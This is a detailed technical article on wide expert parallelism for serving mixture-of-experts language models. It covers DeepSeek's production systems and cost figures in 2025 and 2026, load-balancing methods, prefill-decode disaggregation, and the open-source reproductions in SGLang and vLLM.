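# Wide expert parallelism for serving giant mixture-of-experts models

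## Why the experts are spread over many chips

Wide expert parallelism is a method of running very large language models on dozens or hundreds of chips. It applies to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Operators put different experts on different chips and send each piece of text to the chips that hold the experts it needs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models, runs its own service this way, and open-source projects have copied its design. Engineers write the width after the letters EP, so EP64 means experts spread over 64 chips. "Wide" usually means spread over more than one node, a server with eight chips.

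### What a mixture-of-experts model computes

A language model passes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small network that scores the experts and picks a few for each token.

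DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because it is thoroughly documented. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers. The first three layers have no experts. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight per token, and one shared expert, which processes every token. The layer sums the eight outputs, weighted by their router scores, and adds the shared expert's output. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, called the active parameters.

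Each expert consists of three matrices that connect the 7,168 numbers representing a token to 2,048 internal ones, so it has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, weights. The 256 experts in each of 58 layers hold 654 billion weights in total, about 97% of the model, so the placement of the experts determines where nearly all of the model's weights are stored.

Serving a request has two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and is limited by arithmetic speed. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each token, and is limited by how fast memory can be read. The system stores attention data for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess them at every step. When a new request begins with text the system has already processed, the system can reuse that part of the cache (a cache hit). DeepSeek-V3 compresses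 its cache to 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, that is 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure and gives 516 KB per token for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B.

Decode is wasteful for a single user because reading a weight from memory takes far longer than multiplying one token by it. The standard remedy is batching, in which the system advances many users' sequences together, one token each per step, so that every weight it reads serves all of them. This works directly in an ordinary model, but an MoE model sends the tokens to different experts, so each expert's weights serve only part of the batch. If routing were random and even, a batch of 32 tokens would use 64% of DeepSeek-V3's experts in a layer, with an average of one token per expert, and a batch of 128 would use 98%, with an average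 of four. The chips would therefore read most of the model's weights to do very little arithmetic.

In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller MoE model. At a batch size of 64, raising the number of experts in use from 16 to 128 made the layer 4.7 times slower. Changing the batch size while holding that number fixed made little difference.

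### How many tokens keep an expert busy

Suppose B tokens pass through a layer together. Each goes to 8 of 256 experts, so an expert receives B/32 tokens on average. The chip holding that expert must read its 44 million weights, which take one byte each in the 8-bit format FP8, and perform two operations per weight for every token the expert receives. DeepSeek ran V3 on Nvidia's H800, which Zhao and colleagues describe as similar to the H100 but with slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic. The H100's nominal peaks are about 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and about 2,000 trillion FP8 operations per second.

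At those rates the chip reads one expert in 13 microseconds and computes on it in 0.044 microseconds per token, so the two times are equal at about 300 tokens. That number is the chip's arithmetic rate divided by twice its memory bandwidth, and it doesn't depend on the expert's size. For each expert to receive 300 tokens, the batch must be 32 times as large, or about 9,550 tokens. Decode handles one token per sequence at each step, so the system needs about 9,550 conversations in progress at once.

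Every conversation needs room for its cache. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the open-source serving program SGLang, cites an average cached length of 4,989 tokens from DeepSeek's production figures. At that length, each conversation's cache takes up 350 MB. The table shows what one chip would have to hold if operators spread 9,550 conversations and each layer's 256 experts evenly over different numbers of chips, and copied all other weights to every chip.

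| Held by each chip | 8 chips | 32 chips | 72 chips | 144 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,194 | 299 | 133 | 66 |
| KV cache | 419 GB | 105 GB | 47 GB | 23 GB |
| Routed experts | 82 GB | 20 GB | 9 GB | 5 GB |
| All other weights | 17 GB | 17 GB | 17 GB | 17 GB |
| Total | 518 GB | 142 GB | 73 GB | 45 GB |

An H800 has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them have 640 GB, which is too little for the model's 671 GB of weights even before any conversations are stored. On 144 chips, the weights and conversations fit with memory left over. Each chip handles a modest number of conversations, and each expert receives tokens from the conversations on all the chips.

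Spreading the experts over more chips also shortens each step, because each chip has fewer expert weights to read. Reading 82 GB of them takes 24 milliseconds, while reading 5 GB takes about 1.4 milliseconds. DeepSeek cites both larger batches and lower latency as reasons in the overview of its inference system, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces.

The estimate assumes peak speeds, perfectly even routing and communication that takes no time, and it reserves no memory for intermediate results. It also leaves out attention. On 144 chips, reading 23 GB of cache takes about 7 milliseconds per step, five times as long as reading the experts, so beyond some width, reducing expert reads further gains little. Also left out is multi-token prediction, with which DeepSeek-V3 can guess an extra token and check it in the same pass. Zhao and colleagues note that this enlarges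 each expert's batch without adding users. Efficiency rises gradually towards 300 tokens per expert and then levels off. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the usual decode batch somewhat lower, within 256 tokens per expert, with memory access still the bottleneck.

How widely the experts need to be spread depends on the chip as much as on the model. Nvidia's H20, built for the Chinese market, has about 4 TB/s of bandwidth but only about 300 trillion FP8 operations per second. The same formula gives a threshold of roughly 37 tokens per expert, or 1,200 conversations, which fit on 16 chips with 96 GB each. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a deployment on H20s that uses EP16 for decode and no expert parallelism for prefill. Its stated reasons are latency targets and smaller fault domains (the group of chips that a single failure can stop), but the calculation also supports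 using 16 chips for decode.

### One layer, step by step

Under expert parallelism, a token goes through an MoE layer as follows.

1. Attention. Every chip holds a full copy of the attention weights and runs attention only for its own conversations, whose caches stay in its memory. This is data-parallel attention.
2. Routing. The same chip scores each of its tokens against the 256 experts, picks eight, and looks up which chips hold them.
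3. Dispatch. It sends a copy of the token's 7,168 numbers, at one byte each, to every one of those chips.
4. Expert computation. The receiving chips sort the incoming tokens by expert and run each expert once over all the tokens that have arrived for it.
5. Combine. They send the results back at two bytes per number. The token's home chip weights and adds them, includes the shared expert's output, and goes on to the next layer.

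Dispatch and combine are all-to-all exchanges, in which any chip may send tokens to any other, so the whole group must stay synchronized. In vLLM, another open-source serving program, a chip with no requests of its own still runs dummy passes because other chips may send tokens to its experts.

Tensor parallelism, the older alternative, cuts each weight matrix into slices, so that every chip computes part of every token's result and the chips add up their parts at each layer. This can work well within one node, but it scales poorly to many chips. Splitting an expert 2,048 columns wide across 16 chips leaves each with 128 columns, which LMSYS gives as a common alignment boundary for chips like the H100. Splitting it across 144 chips leaves about 14, well below that boundary. In DeepSeek-V3, tensor parallelism also duplicates the compressed cache, because all attention heads share the same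 compressed entry and chips that divide the heads must each keep the entire cache. Eight chips then store eight copies, which prevents the batch from growing.

The ranking reverses for small batches. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its 550-billion-parameter MoE model, finds tensor parallelism better for fast replies to a few users, because slicing divides the weight reads among chips and the results they must add up are tiny. Expert parallelism is better for high throughput. The choice depends on how an operator weighs total output per chip against interactivity, the tokens per second that one user receives.

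### Hiding the transfers

The exchanges move about 10 MB of data for each token of text produced. In each of 58 layers, eight copies of a token travel out at one byte per number and back at two, which adds up to 172 KB. H800 nodes communicate over InfiniBand, a data-center network, at a nominal 50 GB/s per chip. With 66 conversations per chip, the transfers for one layer would take about 230 microseconds if they all crossed that network. A chip's two experts need only about 26 microseconds to do their computation, so without some remedy the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

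DeepSeek hides the transfer time by splitting the batch into two halves that take turns, one computing while the other's tokens travel. During decode, the transfers overlap mostly with attention. The report on DeepSeek's next model generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), counts 6hd operations and 3h bytes for each token sent to an expert, where h is the token's width and d is the expert's. That is 2d operations per byte, or 4,096 for DeepSeek-V3. To hide the transfers behind expert computation alone, an H800 at peak speed would need a network of about 490 GB/s, ten times what InfiniBand provides. The decode plan in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* therefore overlaps one half's attention with the other half's entire dispatch, expert and combine sequence.

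Splitting makes the chips read each expert's weights twice, once for each half. An operator needs twice as many conversations to give each half 300 tokens per expert. That raises the total in the table from 45 to 68 GB on 144 chips, which still fits, but on 72 chips the total rises to about 119 GB, which is too much.

LMSYS reports that in tests of SGLang, overlapping computation and communication raised prefill throughput by 27 to 35%. In decode, it raised throughput by 25.5% at 256 tokens per chip but lowered it by 27% at 32 tokens, breaking even somewhere between 64 and 128. Before each step, vLLM decides for all its chips together whether splitting the batch is worthwhile. *DeepSeek-V4* refines the idea with a single fused program that divides the experts into waves and overlaps computation and communication across them. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

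Even when communication and computation overlap perfectly, transfer time limits speed. Zhao and colleagues assume one expert per chip, 32 tokens per chip and negligible computing time. Over InfiniBand, the transfers take 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-scale system that joins 72 chips by one very fast internal network, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second. That figure is purely theoretical, as they note, but the ratio between the two limits explains why rack-scale systems suit this method so well.

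### Evening out the load

The chips in a group have to wait for one another, so the busiest chip limits the speed of the whole group. DeepSeek trained V3 to use its experts evenly by steering the router away from overloaded ones. But when live traffic covers only a few subjects, some experts still get more work than others, and the imbalance grows with the number of chips.

DeepSeek's Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) uses statistics on recent traffic to duplicate busy experts and place them so that each chip has a similar expected load. For example, it can add 32 duplicates to the original 256 experts, making 288. The system repeats this periodically, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests every ten minutes. The duplicates also let operators use chip counts that aren't powers of two, such as 72 or 144, which divide 288 evenly. LMSYS measured speedups from EPLB of 1.49 times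 in prefill and 2.54 times in decode. These are probably near the upper end, because the test traffic matched the statistics EPLB had used to place the experts.

Periodic placement cannot adjust to individual batches. In June 2026 SGLang's developers tested two methods that can, described in LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB*. One of them, Waterfill, changes where the shared expert runs. Every token needs this expert, and normally the token's home chip runs it, however busy that chip is. Waterfill counts the routed tokens arriving at each chip and sends more of the shared expert's work to the less loaded ones. By default it considers only the token's home chip and the chips the token already visits, to avoid adding traffic.

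By default, EPLB divides an expert's tokens equally among the copies it has made. LPLB uses the same copies but chooses how to divide the tokens by solving a small linear program for each layer and batch. The program minimizes the load on the busiest chip, while requiring the loads of each expert's copies to add up to that expert's actual total. All chips start from the same token counts and reach the same solution, so they don't need to exchange it. Neither method changes the model's output, because every copy of an expert has identical weights.

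The gains are small. On 16 chips running DeepSeek-V3, Waterfill raised throughput by 1.5 to 4.7%, and on the newer DeepSeek-V4 Flash by up to 4.9%. LPLB raised it by 0.8 to 7.3% where duplicates existed and lowered it by 1 to 1.6% where there were none, because it still took time to run but had nothing to choose between. These tests essentially measure prefill, since each request produced a single token. In the same runs on DeepSeek-V3, EPLB's placement alone added only 5 to 15%, far less than in the 2025 experiment, and the narrower setup probably explains part of the difference. LPLB may not help more in very wide deployments, since LMSYS expects little imbalance to remain when batches are huge and the traffic is varied.

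### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill easily reaches the 300-token threshold. Two prompts of 5,000 tokens supply as many tokens as 10,000 conversations do in one decode step. Once the weights fit, spreading the experts over more chips helps prefill little and adds traffic between nodes. DeepSeek therefore uses fewer chips for prefill than for decode. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out a plan for 32 chips per prefill unit and 320 per decode unit, with one expert per chip in decode. DeepSeek's later overview gives 32 and 144.

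Using different widths for prefill and decoding requires two groups of machines, an arrangement called prefill-decode disaggregation. This also prevents long prompts from interrupting other users' decoding, as they do on shared machines. Expert parallelism makes that problem worse because, as vLLM's developers point out, one long prefill can hold up the entire group. DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, has a high-volume mode for prefill and a low-delay mode for decoding, and SGLang could not run both in one group alongside data-parallel attention. The two phases favor somewhat different experts, so each group benefits from its own EPLB placement.

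The drawback is that the KV cache must move from the prefill server to the decode server. In SGLang, the two servers first pair up, and the decode server reserves memory for the cache. The prefill server processes the prompt and writes the finished cache directly into that memory over the network in the background. The decode server then starts generating. For a 5,000-token prompt, the 350 MB cache would take about 7 milliseconds to transfer over one 50 GB/s link, while a cache the size of Llama-3.1 405B's would take about 50 milliseconds. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a chip loads cache data from its server's main memory, the transfer can compete with the expert exchanges for the same internal connection and cause delays.

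Nvidia measured a throughput gain of up to roughly 10% from disaggregation for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* on workloads dominated by long prompts, and expects more as the software matures. That gain is modest compared with the effect of batch size, but disaggregation also spares users noticeable pauses in the middle of an answer, which throughput does not measure.

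## DeepSeek's production systems, 2025 and 2026

On March 1, 2025, DeepSeek published an overview of the system that served V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3. The overview included traffic and cost figures for one day. In October 2026, the company released DeepInfer, the software behind its newer V4.1 Flash service, along with a few production figures. Readers can recalculate the 2025 figures from their components, but recalculating the 2026 figures requires an assumption about the traffic, and much of what those figures seem to show depends on that assumption.

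### The 2025 layout

According to the English text that Atlas Cloud reproduces, DeepSeek ran prefill in units of 4 nodes (32 H800 chips) and decode in units of 18 nodes (144 chips). Each unit held 32 duplicate experts per layer, so each chip held nine routed experts per layer in prefill and two in decode. Every chip also ran its own copy of the shared expert. Over 58 layers, the routed experts took up 23 GB on a prefill chip and 5 GB on a decode chip.

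Three load balancers spread work evenly across the chips. EPLB placed the duplicate experts, and the other two assigned requests to chips. Attention work during prefill grows faster than prompt length, so ten 1,000-token prompts need much less of it than one 10,000-token prompt, although both send the same number of tokens to the experts. The prefill balancer therefore tried to equalize both attention work and token counts. The decode balancer equalized the amount of KV cache on each chip, which determines the chip's attention work, and the number of requests, which determines how many tokens the chip dispatches at each step.

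When traffic fell at night, DeepSeek moved some of the nodes to research and training. V3 and R1 together occupied 278 nodes at peak and 226.75 on average.

### One day of traffic

The two models received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens between noon on February 27 and noon on February 28, 2025, Beijing time. The system found the KV cache for 342 billion of the input tokens (56.3%) on disk. DeepSeek reported that a prefill node processed an average of 73,700 input tokens per second, including cache hits, and a decode node generated an average of 14,800 output tokens per second.

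These figures are consistent. At 73,700 tokens per second, a node handles 6.37 billion a day, so the input needed 95.5 nodes. By the same calculation, the output needed 131.4, for a total of 226.9, almost exactly the reported average. This also resolves a discrepancy between versions of the text. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of the Chinese original, gives the same rates per H800 instead of per node, but at those rates 28 nodes would have been enough for the whole service.

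The rates also show how full the experts were. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average, so a node producing 14,800 tokens per second was serving about 700 conversations at once, or 88 per chip. A 144-chip unit was therefore serving about 12,700. With one token from each conversation per step, an expert received about 400 tokens, or 200 in each half of the split batch. Those 200 tokens are somewhat below the 300-token threshold and within the 256 that DeepSeek had called usual for V3. At the average cached length of 4,989 tokens, 88 conversations need 31 GB, which fits in an 80 GB chip beside about 22 GB of weights. DeepSeek was evidently running its service close to the theoretically recommended point.

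### What the 545% means

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. An average of 1,814 chips over 24 hours is 43,536 chip-hours, which cost $87,072 at that price. DeepSeek calculated revenue by pricing every token from both models at R1's rates, which were $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 per million uncached input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. These come to $47,880, $146,300 and $367,920 respectively, or $562,100 in total. DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and rounding explains the difference.

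Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. As a share of revenue, which is how companies usually state margins, the profit is 84.5%. Revenue per chip-hour was $12.91, against an assumed cost of $2.

DeepSeek called this revenue theoretical and wrote that it earned substantially less because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and discounts applied at night. It did not disclose its actual revenue. Still, 15.5% of the theoretical sum would have covered the chip rental, so DeepSeek could have given away most of its tokens without losing money on chips.

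The cost figure is also incomplete. It covers only chip rental, leaving out training, research, staff and the disks that held the cache. It also excludes the hours at night when DeepSeek used some of the chips for other work. Counting all 278 nodes around the clock raises the cost to $106,752 and lowers the margin only slightly, to 81% of revenue. The unpaid traffic and the omitted research costs matter far more to whether the company made a profit.

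The cost per token is more reliable because it does not depend on what customers paid. Dividing the rental cost between the two groups of nodes gives about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.14 per million uncached input tokens. R1's list prices were about seven times the output cost and four times the input cost.

### V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1 Flash on September 10, 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, compared with 37 billion for every token in V3. DeepSeek designed it for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools. Agents send the model far more text than it generates.

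The saving on input comes from a change in how the model fills its cache. In an ordinary model, each layer computes its cache entries from its own input, so a prompt token must pass through every layer. V4.1 Flash has 40 layers, and its last 20 (the decoder) compute their long-range cache entries directly from the output of the 20th layer. Most prompt tokens can therefore stop after the 20th layer. Sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, still needs a separate computation in every layer, so the system also sends the last 128 tokens of the prompt through the decoder. A 10,000-token prompt then takes about 203,000 passes of one token through one layer, instead of 400,000. Reconstructing the sliding window exactly would require sending 2,560 tokens through the decoder, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that sending only 128 has a negligible effect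 on quality.

The cache is also much smaller. Its long-range part takes up 890 bytes per token, 79 times less than V3's 70,272. The model merges neighboring tokens into shared entries, lets several layers use the same entries, and stores most of the numbers in four bits. A context of a million tokens needs 890 MB, as much as V3 needed for about 12,700 tokens. The sliding window adds a fixed amount, regardless of context length.

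In addition to the 552 billion parameters, the model has 196 billion in lookup tables called Engram, which are indexed by sequences of two to four tokens. Those sequences are available before the system reaches the layers that use the tables, so it can fetch the entries from the servers' main memory in the background without having to keep the tables in the chips' own memory.

The small cache weakens one of the reasons for spreading experts widely. The 9,550 conversations that keep V3's experts busy need 3.3 TB of cache, but would need only 42 GB in V4.1 Flash's format. Agents' longer contexts reduce this saving. At 100,000 tokens each, the same number of conversations would need 850 GB even in this format. Spreading experts widely still gives each chip fewer expert weights to read, whatever the cache size.

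### How DeepInfer runs the model

DeepSeek released DeepInfer on October 20, 2026. It supports only V4.1 Flash for now and runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950, according to *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026). It uses EP2 to EP8 for prefill and EP64 to EP128 for decode, according to *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Prefill runs on ordinary 8-chip machines and decode on rack-scale systems of 64 to 128 chips, and the service automatically adjusts the proportion of each as traffic changes. The smallest deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 chips for each phase.

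Prefill now uses at most one node, down from four. Larger chip memories probably made this possible, because prefill is spread across many chips mainly to fit the weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, the 552 billion parameters take up 276 GB, so EP2 requires at least 138 GB per chip unless the operator also divides the model in some other way, and an H800 has 80 GB. Decode still runs across many chips, but its exchanges now travel over a rack's internal network, while V3's had to cross InfiniBand.

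In a wide group, a short pause on one server can hold up 128 chips. One cause of pauses is the work the server's CPU does between steps, when it records the results and assembles the next batch. DeepInfer lets the CPU prepare the next step while the chips are still computing the current one. V4.1 Flash predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, so the CPU has to prepare the next step before the number of tokens each conversation will keep is known. The scheduler therefore reserves cache space for every token still in progress, and the chips correct the lengths and positions once the check is complete. The chips still have to wait if the CPU's work takes longer than their computation.

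DSpark, a small draft model, proposes five tokens at a time and estimates how likely the main model is to accept each one. Checking a token that the main model rejects wastes computation in the experts, so the system checks only the tokens it is likely to accept. According to Riley, this cuts the number of checked tokens by about 30%, and DeepSeek estimated a throughput gain of 4 to 7% at its production load.

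DeepSeek keeps the long-range cache in a separate storage cluster of about 100 PiB (113 million GB). 卜 reported in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that entries from agents stay there for three days and entries from chatbots for seven. The cluster can read up to 10 TiB per second. The sliding-window part stays in the servers' own memory for about 180 seconds, and more than 98% of requests for it succeed. When one fails, the system recomputes the last 128 tokens.

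### 155 trillion tokens and $38 an hour

According to DeepSeek's documents, one cluster running this service handles 155 trillion tokens a day, and revenue at off-peak prices comes to $38 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines off-peak as the hours when its API (the paid interface for programs) costs half the peak rate, which applies for seven hours on each weekday. The $38 figure therefore uses the lower of two price lists. 卜 mistakenly describes these prices as off-peak electricity prices. Like the 2025 figure, the $38 seems to value all traffic at list prices rather than count the money received.

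The token total is 200 times the 776 billion of February 2025, but most of it is probably cached input. An agent resends its whole history with every tool call, so ten calls with a history of 100,000 tokens add a million input tokens to the total, although the model has to process only the few new ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, benchmarks chips by replaying real coding-agent sessions and also finds that most of each request comes from the cache.

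*DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* (龙) reported the most detailed outside estimate, by Zephyr, an investment researcher on the social network X. Zephyr assumed that 97% of the tokens were cached input, 2% uncached input and 1% output. The table applies this mix to the 155 trillion tokens at the off-peak prices that Yotta Labs (2026) lists.

| | Tokens per day, February 2025 | Price per million | Tokens per day, October 2026 (estimate) | Price per million, off-peak |
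|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | 150 trillion | $0.003 |
| Uncached input | 266 billion | $0.55 | 3.1 trillion | $0.15 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | 1.6 trillion | $0.60 |

Cached input rose about 440-fold, while uncached input rose 12-fold and output 9-fold. Storing and reading cached tokens takes some resources, but much less than computing the others, and DeepSeek charges 200 times as much for an output token as for a cached input token. Cached tokens also add little computation to decode, since lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter.

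The assumed mix fits DeepSeek's other figures well. With this mix, the day's traffic would be worth $1.85 million, which implies a cluster of about 2,020 chips at $38 per chip-hour. In its launch notice, DeepSeek invited operators planning "2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster" to get in touch, so that is probably a standard cluster size. Reading 150 trillion cached tokens a day at 890 bytes each takes about 1.4 TiB per second on average, well within the storage cluster's limit. With V3's cache format, it would take 111 TiB per second, eleven times the limit. These matches don't prove that the assumed mix is correct. If 95% of the tokens were cached, 3% uncached and 2% output, the same revenue per chip-hour would imply about 3,300 chips.

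Zephyr put the margin at 84.2 to 96.1% of revenue by comparing DeepSeek's $38 of revenue per chip-hour with an assumed chip cost of $6 or $1.50 an hour. The traffic mix doesn't affect this range. It was used in an earlier calculation, along with benchmark speeds of 80,000 tokens per second per chip in prefill and 16,000 in decode, that gave a theoretical $49 per chip-hour. The $38 is 78% of that. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* lists a narrower range of costs for a cloud company that owns its chips, from $1.86 an hour for a chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 to $2.31 for one in the newer GB300. Those costs would put the margin at 94 to 95%. DeepSeek's own chip costs may be quite different, and all these estimates leave out training, salaries and the storage cluster.

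With prices held fixed, DeepSeek's serving became 12 or 42 times as productive per chip-hour between 2025 and 2026, depending on the price list used. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, the 2025 traffic would have earned $3.26 per chip-hour, compared with $38 for the estimated 2026 traffic. At R1's prices, the estimated 2026 traffic would earn about $540, compared with $12.91 for the 2025 traffic. The threefold difference between $12.91 and $38 is not a measure of productivity, because the chips, the model, the prices and the share of cached input all changed.

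The work done per chip can be estimated without prices by multiplying the uncached input and output tokens by the active parameters, leaving out attention. By this estimate, each chip did about 2.8 times as much work per day in 2026 as in 2025, if the mix and the cluster size are right. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has more than twice the H100's nominal arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which could account for most of that increase. On these numbers, the large gains since 2025 came mainly from reusing the cache and from a model that computes less per token, and less from newer chips. DeepSeek was already using its chips efficiently in 2025, so there was less to gain from better scheduling and placement of the experts.

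## Open reproductions on Nvidia hardware: SGLang, vLLM and Dynamo

In May 2025, two months after DeepSeek published its overview, SGLang's developers reproduced the system with open-source software on 12 nodes with eight H100s each. With 2,000-token prompts, LMSYS reported throughput of 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per node, and up to five times the output throughput of tensor parallelism on the same machines. It put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens.

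### SGLang on 96 H100s

DeepSeek had already released several of the main parts, including DeepEP, EPLB and DeepGEMM, a library that multiplies the experts' matrices. In prefill, DeepGEMM takes a variable number of tokens for each expert, packed one after another. In decode, it gives every expert a fixed-size block and skips the unused rows. Fixed sizes let SGLang record a step's sequence of GPU operations once and replay it, which avoids the delay of launching each operation separately.

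The developers tested prefill and decode separately, each time assuming that the other phase had unlimited capacity. Prefill ran on four nodes (EP32) and decode on nine (EP72). Together they would have needed 13 nodes, but the cluster had 12, so the two tests cannot have run at the same time.

The comparison system used tensor parallelism in groups of 16 chips. SGLang's new design was up to 3.3 times faster in prefill and 5.2 times faster in decode. LMSYS attributes the decode gain mainly to a batch four times as large. With 256 conversations on each of 72 chips, an expert received 576 tokens per step, or 288 in each half of the split batch, just below the 300-token threshold. In a 16-chip group with a quarter as many conversations per chip, an expert would have received about 32 tokens per step.

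SGLang could not yet fully combine multi-token prediction with data-parallel attention, so its developers simulated the combination to compare SGLang with DeepSeek's own system. They doubled the batch, halved the cache length, added dummy operations to slow attention to DeepSeek's speed, and assumed that the model would accept 70% of the guessed tokens. This gave 17,373 output tokens per second per node with 4,000-token contexts, 6.6% below DeepSeek's published performance profile. Prefill was 20% below the profile, and simulating perfectly even routing narrowed the gap to about 6%. The profile is a test result, which is easier to match than the same speed under live traffic, and its prefill is about twice as fast as DeepSeek's prefill in production.

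SGLang reached 22,300 output tokens per second without multi-token prediction, but this throughput depended on slow replies. Each user would have received about 11 tokens per second, after waiting two to five seconds for the first one. DeepSeek's users received tokens about twice as fast and had contexts more than twice as long, which helps explain why SGLang's nodes produced 50% more tokens than DeepSeek's.

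### What the $0.20 covers

LMSYS gives no hourly price, but its figures imply $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek had assumed. A node producing 22,282 tokens per second makes 80 million tokens an hour. At $0.20 per million, those tokens cost $16, or $2 for each of the node's eight chips. The $0.20 therefore covers only the cost of fully loaded decode nodes.

Leaving out prefill is defensible if customers pay for input separately, as they do with DeepSeek's API. But the total cost of an answer includes its input, which costs about $0.085 per million tokens by the same method. DeepSeek's traffic in February 2025 included 1.6 uncached input tokens for every output token, which would raise the cost to $0.33 per million output tokens. Using the results for 4,000-token contexts, including the simulated one, raises it to $0.40. It rises to about $0.49 if the operator also pays for idle machines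 at night, assuming DeepSeek's ratio of average to peak use.

This is still only about half the price LMSYS used for comparison, since it described $0.20 as roughly one-fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. The method is still cheap by that comparison, although its true cost is probably at least double the published figure.

Keeping the machines busy is harder. At full speed, the nine decode nodes would produce 17 billion tokens a day, about a tenth of the output of DeepSeek's service in February 2025. The three prefill nodes could process 78 prompts per second at 2,000 tokens each, so answers would have to average about 2,560 tokens to keep the decode nodes busy. With shorter answers, the operator would need more prefill nodes.

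### Dynamo and vLLM

One job of Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software for serving models on many nodes, is to match the two groups of machines to the traffic. Dynamo runs on top of an engine such as SGLang, vLLM or Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM, which does the computation. The vLLM project lists three main functions. A router sends each request to a worker that already holds the matching part of the KV cache. The KV Block Manager moves cache data out of the chips' memory when space runs short. The Planner adjusts capacity to the load. According to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), Dynamo also tracks which workers are running and healthy.

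Routing matters because, with data-parallel attention, each chip keeps its own cache. If a long conversation returns to the wrong chip, the system has to process all of it again. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports an example from MiniMax M3, a model of about 430 billion parameters, running on GB200 chips. With 32 sessions in progress, the system found 28.8% of the input in its cache, when 96% was theoretically possible, so it computed about 18 times as much input as necessary.

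vLLM added wide expert parallelism too. In December 2025 its developers reported 2,200 tokens per second per chip on a cluster of H200s (H100s with more and faster memory) connected by InfiniBand. Earlier tests had reached about 1,500. They attribute the gain to faster low-level code and to splitting the decode batch in two. SGLang had reached 2,785 on the older H100, but its developers had tuned that test for maximum throughput, while vLLM calls its conditions "production-like", so the figures don't show which program is faster.

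### From eight-chip nodes to racks

The GB200 NVL72 removes the slow network between nodes. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reported in June 2025 that SGLang decoded 7,583 tokens per second per chip on 48 of the rack's chips. In September, the second part of the series reported a higher decoding rate of 13,386 and added prefill results. The table shows the steps, all for 2,000-token inputs.

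| Tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| H100, May 2025 | 6,818 | 2,785 |
| GB200, June 2025 | – | 7,583 |
| GB200, September 2025, original precision | 18,471 | 9,087 |
| GB200, September 2025, lower precision | 26,156 | 13,386 |

Decode became 4.8 times faster, in steps of 2.7, 1.2 and 1.5 times. Most of the first step came from hardware, since a GB200 chip has about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 2.5 times its FP8 speed. It also has more memory for conversations, and the rack's network is fast enough that SGLang no longer had to split the batch. The second step came from software. The third came mainly from storing the experts in four bits and the cache in eight, which LMSYS found had a negligible effect on accuracy. The effect of lower precision can't be fully isolated, because that version also used different low-level code and its experts were not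 as evenly matched in load balance with the earlier version's.

Replies were still slow in the September test, which ran 1,408 conversations on each chip, so each user received fewer than 10 tokens per second. Each expert received about 2,100 tokens per step, roughly seven times the number needed to keep it busy. LMSYS found that cutting the batch to 768 conversations per chip lowered throughput by only about a tenth, which would make replies about 65% faster.

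SGLang's prefill groups shrank instead, from 32 H100s each in May to four GB200 chips in September, or two at the lower precision. When the weights didn't fit, SGLang kept some in the server's main memory and fetched them just before use. Small groups need less communication, and a failure stops fewer chips.

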